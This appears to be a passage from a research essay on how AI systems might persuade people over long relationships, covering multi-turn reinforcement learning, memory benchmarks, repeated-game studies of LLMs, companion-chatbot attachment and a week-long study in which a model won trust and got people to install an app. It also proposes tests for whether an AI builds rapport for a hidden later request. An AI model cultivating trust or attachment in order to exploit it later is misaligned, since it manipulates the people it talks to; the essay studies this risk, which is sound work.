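Suppose now that the resident makes no mistakes and only wants to learn whether it is better to send the official a summary of what neighbouring towns spend or to ask him for his own figures. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later result. A simple calculation shows roughly how hard this becomes over a long horizon.

Suppose the final result is the sum of T contributions, one from each turn, which vary independently and have the same variance. Asking for his figures adds 0.2 of a single turn's standard deviation to the total, however long the relationship lasts. But the total has T times the variance of one turn, because the variances of independent contributions add.

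To detect the benefit with a 5% significance test and an 80% chance of success, a researcher needs this many complete episodes for each of the two options:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × T / 0.2² = 392T

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the chance of success. A single turn requires 392 episodes per option, while a hundred turns require 39,200.

Each episode is also a hundred times as long, so the total work grows with T squared. Beth Barnes imagined a budget of $100 million, which would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. If each conversation is one turn and gets its own result, that is enough for about 38,000 comparisons of this kind. If the money is spent on relationships of a hundred ten-minute meetings each, it pays for 300,000 relationships, which is not quite enough for four comparisons.

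A researcher could get more from the same budget by varying every choice at once, so that each relationship contributes to a hundred comparisons. The researcher could then answer about 380 questions, provided the effect of one choice did not depend on the others. This is closer to what reinforcement learning does, but the same money would still answer a hundred times as many questions if spent on single conversations.

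The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. If one act decides most of the result, it will stand out much sooner. Identifying which acts helped will take longer if the official's decision is a plain yes or no, which carries less information than a score, or if an act helps only in combination with another.

Software can sometimes make comparisons easier by repeating the same task. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each search question several times and cite the turns it rated as important to the result. Ordinary training on outcomes gives every turn in a run the same credit. Their method gives extra credit to a turn cited only in successful attempts and, early in training, extra blame to a turn cited only in failed ones. On a difficult set of search questions, it beat the strongest competing methods by 8.5 points with a smaller model and 5.6 with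 a larger one. Earlier attempts don't affect the search engine, but the resident can't go back to January and start the year again with the same official.

A complete record of what happened doesn't solve the credit problem either. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, the best found it in 26.8% of programming runs and 32.3% of computer-operation runs. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task did better. So credit assignment is partly a skill that models can learn, but this model learned it from runs in which human annotators could identify and label the mistakes.

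### Learning before the result is in

If the resident could measure each turn's contribution immediately, 392 trials per option would be enough, no matter how many turns the year included. Reinforcement learning has two ways to approximate that measurement: using a value function, which estimates the eventual result from the present situation, and adding rewards along the way.

Suppose she thinks the library has a 50% chance of funding, and lowers this to 42% after the missed call. In June, she can learn from that 8-point drop. If her estimates are good, the drop also leaves out most of the noise that events before and after the call add to the final result. The reward model that chose replies in the British persuasion experiments made estimates of this kind.

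Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, used both methods to train language models in social dialogue. Their model played a character with a private goal, such as getting a friend to play a board game faster, in conversations that usually lasted 10 to 20 turns. For each turn t, the training first calculates how much better or worse things went than expected:

δ(t) = R(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

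Here R(t) is the reward for the turn, V(t) is the estimated value of the situation before it, and V(t + 1) is the estimated value afterwards. The discount γ, set to 0.95, makes later rewards count for less. With no reward and no discount (γ = 1), δ for the missed call would be 0 + 0.42 − 0.50 = −0.08.

The credit for a turn, called its advantage, also includes what happened later:

A(t) = δ(t) + (γλ)δ(t + 1) + (γλ)²δ(t + 2) + …

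Training makes the words of a turn more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With λ also set to 0.95, each further turn counts for about 90% as much as the one before it. A surprise ten turns later still counts for 36% of its original size, which suits short dialogues. After a hundred turns it would count for less than 0.01%, so in a relationship that long, an early act could get credit only if the value estimates already reflected its effect.

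Such estimates take a lot of data. Wang and colleagues report that each training run used 106,000 dialogues, and that a value network learned from the same dialogues as the model it helped train.

For the rewards along the way, another model scored every reply on six dimensions:

- goal advancement: whether the reply moves the speaker closer to the goal
- strategic positioning: whether the tactic suits the situation
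- relational attunement: whether it handles the other person's feelings and dignity well
- persona consistency: whether it fits the character
- contextual coherence: whether it follows from what came before
- turn quality: whether it is natural and concise

The scoring model wrote two to four pass-or-fail questions for each dimension, tailored to each reply, and then answered them. It gave rapport more weight early in a conversation and the goal more weight in the middle. Success at the end earned a separate reward.

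Training raised the rate of achieving goals by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four small open models and four sets of test scenarios (after converting two of the sets from ten-point scores). Much of this gain came from the weakest model, Gemma-3-4B, which improved by 17.6 points on average, compared with 6.4 for the other three.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what mattered. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5.5 playing the other person:

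| Training | Goal achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| Imitating dialogues written by GPT-4o | 57.9% |
| Value function, reward for the result only | 53.2% |
| Scores for each turn, no value function | 53.4% |
| Value function and scores for each turn | 63.3% |

The model learned almost nothing when rewarded only for the result, even with a value function and conversations of 10 to 20 turns. Imitation, which added little in the British experiments, did better here than either half of the method alone. But the researchers do not report repeating the training itself, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

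A larger doubt is whether the gains would carry over to people, because language models played all the partners and judged all the results. Human annotators checked 100 dialogues, and their ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. This is good evidence that the judges rate transcripts much as people do, but the check didn't test whether real people would have answered as the simulated partners did.

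In the board-game example, before training, the model politely told the slow player to take his time, and he then set himself a one-minute limit. The judge gave the model no credit because it had not caused this. After training, the slow player invited the others to call a timer if he stalled again, and the model accepted the offer. In both cases, the player was more willing to change than most people who hold up a game would be.

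### When the scores along the way are wrong

Rewarding each turn helps only if the rewarded turns lead to good results. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained models to handle airline bookings and cancellations for simulated customers. Their first scheme gave a full point for an action on the answer key, 0.3 for looking something up, and 0.1 for other changes to the database. A model with 30 billion parameters completed 58% of new tasks before this training, 54% after training with this scheme, and 68% after training that rewarded only the result.

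Rewarding lookups taught nothing useful, because they were equally common in successful and failed conversations. Changes that were not on the answer key were more common in failed conversations. Likewise, a campaigner who gave herself a point for every friendly email would soon send many of them, whether or not they helped her campaign.

Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the 14-point loss to a lower learning rate, 25% to rewards that spread the training signal over unimportant turns, and only 5% to rewards that pushed in the wrong direction. After they reset the rewards to match how often each kind of action appeared in successes and failures, the model reached 69.5%. That is only 1.5 points better than rewarding the result alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a test of 50 tasks with four attempts each.

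Rewarding only the result worked much better here than it did for the social dialogues. A likely reason is that the program checks the final database exactly, so the result contains little noise. But an earlier attempt to train the same model on results alone, with a different algorithm, had left it at 54%, so the choice of reward is not the only thing that can go wrong.

Another way to avoid waiting for the final result is to score individual replies. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, where they trained a model to persuade real hotel managers to lower their prices on a travel site owned by Alibaba. Their method, REPO, never uses the final deal as a reward. A reward model trained on people's preferences between replies gives the main score. A second model that judges style and procedure can then raise or lower this score, as can fixed rules that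 catch errors such as the wrong price format.

Descriptive knowledge can replace a great deal of waiting for results in such a system. Experienced negotiators could say which of two replies was better before knowing whether the hotel agreed. When reviewers noticed that the model was dealing with only one of several price requests in a call, they could add this problem to the judge's instructions and train the model again. The six dimensions in SocialRL also come from published theories of communication. However, training will reinforce any mistakes in this kind of written advice.

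In a trial with 9,653 real customer conversations, REPO secured agreement on 25.26% of price requests, compared with 19.32% for the company's previous system. The previous system recognised what a manager wanted and responded accordingly. It differed from the new one in more than the training, so the trial can't show how much the training contributed.

The trial also provides little evidence about skill over a long negotiation. The share of hotels that answered the first message rose from 46.72% to 58.86%. Dividing agreements by replies gives about 41% for the old system and 43% for the new one. The two rates have slightly different bases, since one call can cover several requests, and the additional managers who replied may have been harder to persuade. Still, most of the improvement could have come from a better first message.

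### What practice over many turns changed

A model that completes more tasks after training may have learned to take better individual steps or to combine steps better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tried to separate the two by comparing small open models before and after reinforcement learning on whole runs. The tasks, none of which involved persuading anyone, were writing programs and revising them after seeing test results, querying databases, using software tools, and finding a way across a grid.

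The trained models did better only when they had enough turns. These figures for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, give the share of tasks that it solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Task and turns allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, all turns | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Programming, a quarter of the turns | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| Grid, all turns | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Grid, a quarter of the turns | 30.3% | 28.7% |

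With all the turns available, the trained models stayed ahead of the original models even when both had up to 128 attempts at each task, so bad luck on the first few tries does not fully explain the gap.

The researchers next put both versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situation, partway through a task, and sampled 16 next steps from each. They scored programming steps by the share of tests the code passed, and grid moves by their exact value, assuming perfect play afterwards. The trained model's steps were better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average quality of a step fell by 0.097.

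The scoring may explain part of the fall in programming. A program that fails its tests can still be a sensible step if the failure reveals what is wrong, just as a question that doesn't change a councillor's mind may reveal what would. This explanation doesn't apply to the grid, where the score already accounts for the value of later moves.

The pattern reversed after a mistake. When the researchers damaged a program or made a bad move on the grid and then let both models continue, the trained model chose the better next step in 67.3% of programming situations and 65.7% of grid situations. It finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original model, and the grid 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6%. It tended to be weaker than the original model early in a run and stronger later.

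The same asymmetry appears in the resident's calculation, where she still slips but stays on good terms with the official because she recovers often. A model may do well over a long run even if its steps are no better on average, as long as it gets better at the steps that follow a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues used tasks in a computer terminal to measure how surprising the trained model's behaviour was under the original model. Individual actions were only slightly more surprising than the original model's own, with average scores of 12.20 for the trained model and 10.25 for the original. Whole successful runs differed much more. The logarithm of the ratio between a run's probabilities under the trained and original models reached about 228, which makes the run roughly 10 to the power 99 times as likely under the trained model. For the original model's own successful runs, the logarithm was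 26.

Small differences can produce this enormous ratio because it multiplies together the probabilities of every word fragment in the run. If a run contained 20,000 fragments, each would need to be only about 1.1% more likely on average. Unlike the scores for individual actions, the ratio also covers the model's written reasoning, so some of it may reflect a change in that reasoning. The original model could also succeed in another way, without producing that exact text. Its inability to catch up in 128 attempts is stronger evidence that training added something.

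The results suggest that reading can teach a model most of the individual moves in a long strategy without teaching it to keep the strategy going. Each step in a successful run may be one a model would plausibly take after pretraining, much as each step in a year with the official could come from a handbook. But handbooks mostly describe what to do when the previous step has worked. Unlike pretraining, practice over whole runs also makes a model deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

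The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for programs and grids than for people. A person may resent the model for a mistake, which makes the mistake harder to repair, but a program is no harder to fix because the model damaged it. The researchers also inserted the mistakes themselves, and a model might find its own mistakes harder to notice. The models were small, so stronger ones may already recover well without this training.

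The loss of quality in single steps can also be avoided. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns during training and told the model how many it had left. With only a quarter of the turns, it scored 7.5 points higher than a model trained the usual way, and with all of them it did no worse. Its individual steps also stopped getting worse. A model trained with plenty of turns can open poorly and still succeed because it has time to recover. The resident may have a year with the official, but if her first meeting goes badly enough, he may not agree to another.

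## Relationships that last weeks or months

If the official agrees to a second meeting, he brings expectations from the first. He assumes the resident remembers what he told her about his department's overspending and still wants the library she described in March. If she has since passed his draft figures to a newspaper, he may refuse to see her. She also has to decide at which meeting to ask for the money.

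The resident has to remember what she has learned about working with the official, as well as facts about him. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, separates these two kinds of memory. Two assistants serving the same person may need to behave differently because their histories with that person differ. A volunteer who inherited the resident's notes would know everything she knew about the official, but the official would have no reason to trust the volunteer as he trusts her.

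Knowing a particular person seems to matter in some situations and not in others. Maroo and Vemuri (2026), in *When Are Social Ties Associated with Strategic Behavior?*, had 51 pairs of students, some strangers and some close friends, play three games. When one player proposed how to split coins, friends were no more generous than strangers and no better at predicting each other. In the third game, players took turns either passing a growing pot to their partner or ending the game by taking the larger share. Close friends kept passing for longer and expected their partner to do the same. Only 15 of the pairs were close friends, and their friendships already existed, so they may have differed from the strangers in other ways.

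### When keeping a confidence pays

Suppose the official shows the resident unpublished figures at every meeting. If she keeps them to herself, the meeting is worth 3 points to her. If she leaks them, she gets 5 points that time, but from then on he shows her only public documents, which are worth 1 point a meeting. Let δ be the chance, after each meeting, that there will be another. Her expected totals are:

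always keep quiet: 3 / (1 − δ)

leak now: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

| Chance that each meeting is the last | Always keep quiet | Leak now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Giving up the extra 2 points pays only if the relationship is more likely than not to continue.

This argument fails if both of them know which meeting will be the last. She has nothing to lose by leaking then, so he shows her nothing. She therefore has nothing to lose at the meeting before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting, back to the first. Yet people do build reputations in relationships with a known end. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a small doubt about what a player wants is enough to explain this.

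In the library example, the doubt might be a small chance, p, that the resident would never leak, whatever she stood to gain. Suppose the official considers only the meeting in front of him, and that a leak costs him as much as her discretion gains him. He then shows her the figures if he thinks she is at least 50% likely to keep quiet. At the last meeting, p itself has to be at least 50%. With two meetings left, 25% is enough, because even a calculating resident will sometimes keep quiet in order to be trusted once more. Each additional meeting halves the requirement, so with n meetings left he needs only

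p ≥ (1/2)^n

With twelve monthly meetings, that is 1 in 4,096. If he puts the chance at 1%, a calculating resident does best to keep every confidence for the first five months and only then start taking risks. During those months, nobody could tell her from an honest resident. After that, a single leak shows that she is calculating, since an honest resident would never leak.

She also has to decide when to use the trust she has built. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or useful help, and works out when they benefit from exploiting that credibility. Waiting is risky because the official may leave. Suppose his chance of agreeing to fund the library is 50% after four months, 65% after eight and 70% after twelve, but he has a 5% chance each month of moving to another job. The chance that he is still there and says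 yes is then 41%, 43% and 38%, so she should ask at about eight months.

She could also begin with a small request. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) presents a model in which the stakes of a relationship grow over time if the two sides' interests might conflict badly. She would learn something about the official by asking for a spreadsheet in April, with little risk to either of them.

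### Models that know when the game ends

The payoffs in the leaking example come from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of this game with small models and told them that each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions, while OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when this greatly lowered their scores. The models' written explanations often discussed how long the match was likely to last.

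*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in games they were told would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly 100% of the time at first and still did so 57% of the time in the last round, when human players typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated.

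Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like the calculating resident, but this is weak evidence that it can plan over months. The prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and everything that had happened so far, whereas nobody tells the resident which round it is during the year with the official. A player also needs only one rule, to defect in round ten, and the prisoner's dilemma is among the most written-about games.

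### Forty episodes with the same person

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) tested whether models could keep up a relationship through a long series of meetings. It built on SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two characters, each with a private goal, talk and act in everyday scenes. The same pair of characters went through 40 scenes in a row, with a memory of the earlier ones. Some scenes were related. For example, a character might have to ask for a charity donation from someone who had already given to a different charity.

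GPT-4 scored each scene from 0 to 10 on how well a character achieved its goal and how believably it behaved. The believability score was the measure of consistency. GPT-4 also checked for eight faults, such as repeating sentences or taking on the other character's personality. Each fault lowered the believability score by 5 points, so two faults could reduce a perfect score to zero.

When the models received full transcripts of earlier scenes, both scores fell as the scenes went on, most steeply for GPT-4o. Models sometimes confused their current goal with an old one, or themselves with the other character. In a second version, they received a 200- to 300-word summary of each scene, covering what happened, which negotiating methods had worked and what they had learned about the other character. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 then scored almost perfectly throughout, and Llama 3.1 declined much less.

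Most of the 40 scenes could be handled well with no memory at all, so these results mainly show that long transcripts distracted the models. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five harder scenes that depended on earlier ones. The models stayed believable, but their goal scores dropped sharply, even with summaries. People playing the same characters did well throughout and used what they had learned about the other character. The harder test had only five scenes, and all the models date from 2024.

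Results from newer tests are mixed. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 2,000 people over two to three years, with an average of 57 conversations each. The simulated people did not always say what they were thinking. Nine models, mostly smaller and cheaper versions, recalled details of past events correctly 34% of the time on average. They scored 56% on updating their picture of a person when something changed and 29% on emotional support.

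A whole history averaged about 30,000 tokens, which such models can read at once, so length was not the problem. Search tools that picked out relevant passages lowered GPT-5-mini's score on updating its picture of a person from 54% to an average of 44%. This may be because a search for what someone likes can return what they liked two years ago.

Luo (2026), in *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence*, repeatedly trained a small open model (7 billion parameters) on its own attempts at tasks such as organising a team lunch. The model eventually completed as many of the tasks as Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and learning harder tasks did not make it worse at easier ones. This shows that practice in simulation can build lasting skill at a kind of social task, which is different from remembering one person for a year. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which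 may do much better.

Learning only by imitation may also cause problems. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, imagine an office assistant that keeps ignoring colleagues' personal constraints when assigning work. The colleagues stop mentioning them, and the assistant never asks, because people in its training data rarely had to deal with colleagues who had given up on them. The number of possible histories also multiplies with every exchange, as it did in the resident's script. Çelikok and colleagues propose that an AI should imitate people only long enough to learn what its partner wants, then settle on steady behaviour that the partner can adapt to.

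### A month of daily conversations

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford have run the largest experiments on how people respond to such a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

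The researchers adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to make it more or less relationship-seeking, at five fixed strengths. At the most relationship-seeking end, it joked, expressed feelings and showed personal interest in the user, while at the other end it was formal and impersonal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and gave only some of the models access to earlier conversations.

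| Measure (0 to 100) | Relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Moderately warm models produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest put some people off. People rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations rose, and faster with the warmer models. Most of that rise came in the study's final week, so it may partly reflect that people were about to lose access.

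At the end of the four-week study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation in a separate study, although people were not randomly assigned between the two. On average, the rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

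A month of warmth had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The estimated effects were 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, and the margins of error rule out all but small effects. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Longer use may have effects that don't appear within a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Using the app for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But the users chose the app themselves, and failing friendships may lead someone both to turn to a chatbot and to feel worse.

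### A week with a person and a model

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment but did not have the model ask for anything. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) measured both trust and compliance to study the risk that fraudsters will automate long confidence scams. For seven days, 22 people texted with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a trained person and the other was a language model, but participants did not know that either was an AI until the study was over. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

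Participants trusted the model more than the human partner (p = 0.007), and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for the human. They also sent the model most of their messages. When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself a second time, people accepted a simple excuse, so perfect memory was not essential, at least for a week.

The difference in compliance comes from about six people. One partner asked participants to install a productivity app and the other a puzzle app, so some participants may simply have preferred the productivity app. The human partners had only six hours of training, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, though for reasons unrelated to the study. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The trust result is more convincing than the compliance result because it comes from several questionnaires and does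 not depend on the app.

The researchers gave both partners an agenda for each day and told them what to ask for at the end. The model carried out this week-long plan with the help of software that summarised earlier conversations, but the study does not show that the model could devise such a plan itself.

### Attachment without a plan

People may become attached to an AI just because they keep returning to a pleasant partner. The system needs no long-range plan and only has to be good company each time. The evidence from Kirk and colleagues fits this well. Their models had no long-term goal and their warmth setting stayed the same all month, yet people grew more attached. Access to earlier conversations made little difference to attachment, although people clearly noticed whether a model remembered them.

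Other experiments suggest that exposure to AI can be enough to shift people's preferences towards it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had wanted a person. In another study, which followed 981 people for 28 days, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal.

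The effect does not require a modern language model. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites a much older month-long study by Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard, in which a computer character's relationship-building behaviour affected how much people liked and trusted it and whether they wanted to continue interacting with it.

People also don't always return on their own initiative. *RealCompanion* (2026) analysed real conversations between ten people and an AI companion, and the companion had started the exchange on 217 of 430 days, which requires only a timer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either the companion app Replika or word games, and checked four weeks later how far each group had kept going. This comparison is useful because a habit that word games also produce can be explained without a relationship.

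The attachment may still serve somebody's goal. A company that trains models on users' ratings of single conversations will favour warmth, because it appeals most at the start. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about 1 point a year on a ten-point scale. A company could profit from users' attachment without any of its models planning beyond the next reply.

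To find out whether a system builds attachment for a later purpose, researchers could repeat the seven-day study without the daily agendas. They would tell half the models on the first day what they must eventually ask for, and the other half on the seventh. If people complied equally often in both groups, knowing the goal early would have made no difference, and ordinary pleasantness would explain the result. Detecting a difference between compliance rates of 46% and 36% would take about 375 people in each group, far more than the 22 in the original.

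Researchers could also change what the assistant can gain from a relationship partway through it. For example, an assistant working for the library campaign might learn in June that the official is moving to the parks department and will have no say over the budget. If it has been friendly only to get the money, it now has a reason to lose interest in him, whereas an assistant that is friendly to everyone does not. This test can miss an assistant that plans carefully, since it might stay friendly in case the official talks to his successor.

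Announcing when the relationship will end is a third option. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports on models that cooperated about 90% of the time through 15 rounds. Nobody had told them when the game would end, so self-interest could also explain their cooperation, which therefore revealed little about their motives. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses a better design, pairing games that could continue after any round with matched games of fixed length. Any difference in behaviour between the two then comes from the prospect of continuing.

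But a model that becomes unfriendly on the last day may only be following a simple rule about last days. Early actions would be stronger evidence of a plan if they were useful only for the later request and more common when the model had been told the request was coming. For example, an assistant that has been told about the library might ask the official in April when the budget closes. If assistants that haven't been told ask just as often, the question isn't evidence of a plan.

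## Institutions, where many people must act together

Even if the budget official came to trust the resident completely, he could not give her a library, because he only drafts the budget. The council still has to vote on it, and other officials may have to approve the site, the costs and the staffing first. Her chance of success depends both on how persuadable these people are and on the rules for combining their decisions.

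### The same people under different rules

Suppose each person involved would agree to the library with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If a board of nine decides by majority, at least five members must agree, and the chance of that is 73%. If five officials must approve the plan one after another, a single refusal stops it, and the chance that all five approve is 0.6^5, or about 8%.

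| Rule | Each agrees with probability 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five is enough | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Majority of nine | 27% | 73% | 99.9% |
| Two thirds of nine | 10% | 48% | 99% |
| All five in sequence | 1% | 8% | 59% |

A board that decides by majority vote is more likely to agree to the plan than any one member when most members lean towards it, and less likely when most lean against it. When officials must approve the plan in sequence, it is always less likely to pass than any one official is to approve it. Even if a great deal of persuasion raised each official's probability of approving from 0.6 to 0.9, the sequence would succeed less often than the majority vote did at 0.6.

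The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied this kind of multiplication to government programmes. As Alexander (2008), in *Improbable Implementation*, describes it, their model makes the success of any federal programme a paradox, because the chance of getting every approval is so low. Some programmes do succeed, so the model must leave something out. One omission is that officials are not coins that land once. The resident could do several things to improve her odds, again with invented numbers:

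| What she does | Calculation | Chance of full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks each of the five once | 0.6^5 | 8% |
| Gets the five to decide jointly in two meetings | 0.6^2 | 36% |
| Wins the first, which raises the others to 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.9^4 | 39% |
| Asks anyone who refuses a second time | 0.84^5 | 42% |
| Asks for a reading room, which each accepts at 0.9 | 0.9^5 | 59% |

The third tactic works because the approvals are no longer independent. In the extreme case, all the officials think alike, so either everyone agrees (with probability 0.6) or nobody does. The sequence of five then succeeds 60% of the time instead of 8%, and the majority of nine succeeds 60% of the time instead of 73%, so the choice of rule matters only to the extent that the officials might disagree.

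### When everyone waits for everyone else

A plan can also be harder to carry out when each person's choice depends on what others do. Suppose five members of the council's staff want to sign a public letter supporting the library, but the town manager opposes it. He could not punish all five, but he could ruin the careers of any smaller group, so each will sign only if they are sure the other four will.

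The resident visits each in private and convinces all five that the town needs a library. Nobody signs, because none of them knows that the others are convinced. She could visit each one again to say that the other four agree. But the planner would still wonder whether the archivist had been told this too, since an archivist who hadn't would refuse to sign and leave the planner exposed. A third round of visits could settle that doubt, but the planner would then wonder whether the archivist had heard the news from the third round.

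They lack common knowledge, an idea the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If all five announce at a staff meeting that they will sign, their commitment becomes common knowledge at once, because each of them hears the others and can see them listening.

In theory, messages are a poor substitute for a meeting. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989), two players' computers automatically confirm each message and each confirmation, any of which has a small chance of getting lost. However many confirmations arrive, neither player can be sure that the last one sent got through, and perfectly rational players still choose the safe option.

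Real staff probably wouldn't need certainty to sign, but they may need more confidence than the resident expects. If a failed letter would harm each signer nine times as much as a successful one would help, signing is worthwhile only for someone who is at least 90% sure that all four colleagues will sign. Being 95% sure of each colleague isn't enough, since the chance that all four sign is then only 0.95^4, or about 81%.

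A public commitment lets all five act, but they still might not. If everyone at the meeting expects silence, nobody will want to speak first. The resident could instead collect signatures on a letter that she promises to publish only once all five have signed. Signing then carries little risk if they trust her to keep an incomplete list secret.

### Whom to persuade first

In a committee, one member's approval can also be evidence for another. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who wants a committee to approve a project. Each member will either gain G from the project or lose L, and at first nobody knows which. A member can find out by studying a report, which takes an amount c of time and effort. The sponsor decides who gets the report and in what order.

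A member who thinks she will gain with probability p expects pG − (1 − p)L from approving the project unread, so she will do that if p is at least L/(G + L). She will reject it unread if p is below c/G, because the report is then too unlikely to contain good news. If p is above 1 − c/L, she is so confident that checking isn't worth the effort. With G and L both equal to 1 and c equal to 0.1, there are four kinds of member:

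| Chance of gaining | Name in the model | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Hard-core opponent | Rejects without reading |
| 10% to 50% | Mellow opponent | Reads, but won't approve unread |
| 50% to 90% | Moderate ally | Would approve unread, but prefers to read |
| Above 90% | Champion | Approves without reading |

Suppose the library needs approval from both the schools director, who sees a 60% chance that she would benefit, and the finance director, who sees a 40% chance that he would. Any plan that benefits him would also benefit her. If the resident gives the finance director the report, he has a 40% chance of approving, and the schools director then approves too. If the resident gives it to the schools director instead and she approves after reading it, the finance director's estimate rises to 0.4/0.6, or 67%. That is enough for him to approve without reading the report, so the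 plan succeeds 60% of the time. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

The cascade depends on the link between the two directors' interests. If their gains were independent, her approval would tell him nothing, and the resident would have to win him over directly. It also fails if the first person is too friendly:

| Schools director's chance of gaining | Finance director's estimate after she approves | Best chance of success |
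|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 60% |
| 75% | 53% | 75% |
| 85% | 47% | 40% |
| 95% | 40% | 40% |

At 85%, her approval is too predictable to change his mind. At 95%, she doesn't read the report, so he learns nothing from her. In both cases the resident has to go back to the finance director, at 40%. Choosing whom to recruit in a network is different because each contact passes a message on with a fixed probability, however predictable the recruit's support was.

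Adding a person who can block the plan may even help it pass. A finance director with an 8% chance of gaining from the plan would not read the report if he decided alone. But if the plan also needs approval from a schools director with a 15% chance of gaining, and their interests are linked as before, she will read it. Her approval would raise his estimate of his own chance of gaining to 53%, so the plan has a 15% chance of passing instead of none.

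In a larger committee, it is usually better to approach someone other than the member with the deciding vote. Suppose the four most favourable members of the seven-member council put their chances of gaining at 95%, 85%, 70% and 40%, with their interests linked in the same way. The resident needs the fourth member's vote, but she should give the report to the third, because the first wouldn't read it and the second's approval wouldn't convince the fourth.

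The staff letter needed everyone to know who supported it, but Caillaud and Tirole find that a sponsor can sometimes do better by hiding this kind of information. If each of two members will approve when fairly confident that the other has read the report, the sponsor can occasionally show it to neither of them and still win both votes. This fails if the members tell each other before the vote whether they have read it.

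Caillaud and Tirole's model has only one sponsor, so it doesn't cover opponents of the library, who would circulate a report of their own. The resident also has to know the probabilities. She could learn the logic of cascades from their paper in an afternoon, but she would have to learn elsewhere whose approval would impress the finance director.

### What a hardness theorem implies for a town hall

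People who want exactly the same thing may still find it hard to coordinate if each sees different information. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies how hard it is for a computer to plan for such a team. Given a complete description of the situation, a number of steps and a target, the computer must decide whether any set of individual plans would reach that target on average. Each plan specifies what one agent does after every possible sequence of its own observations.

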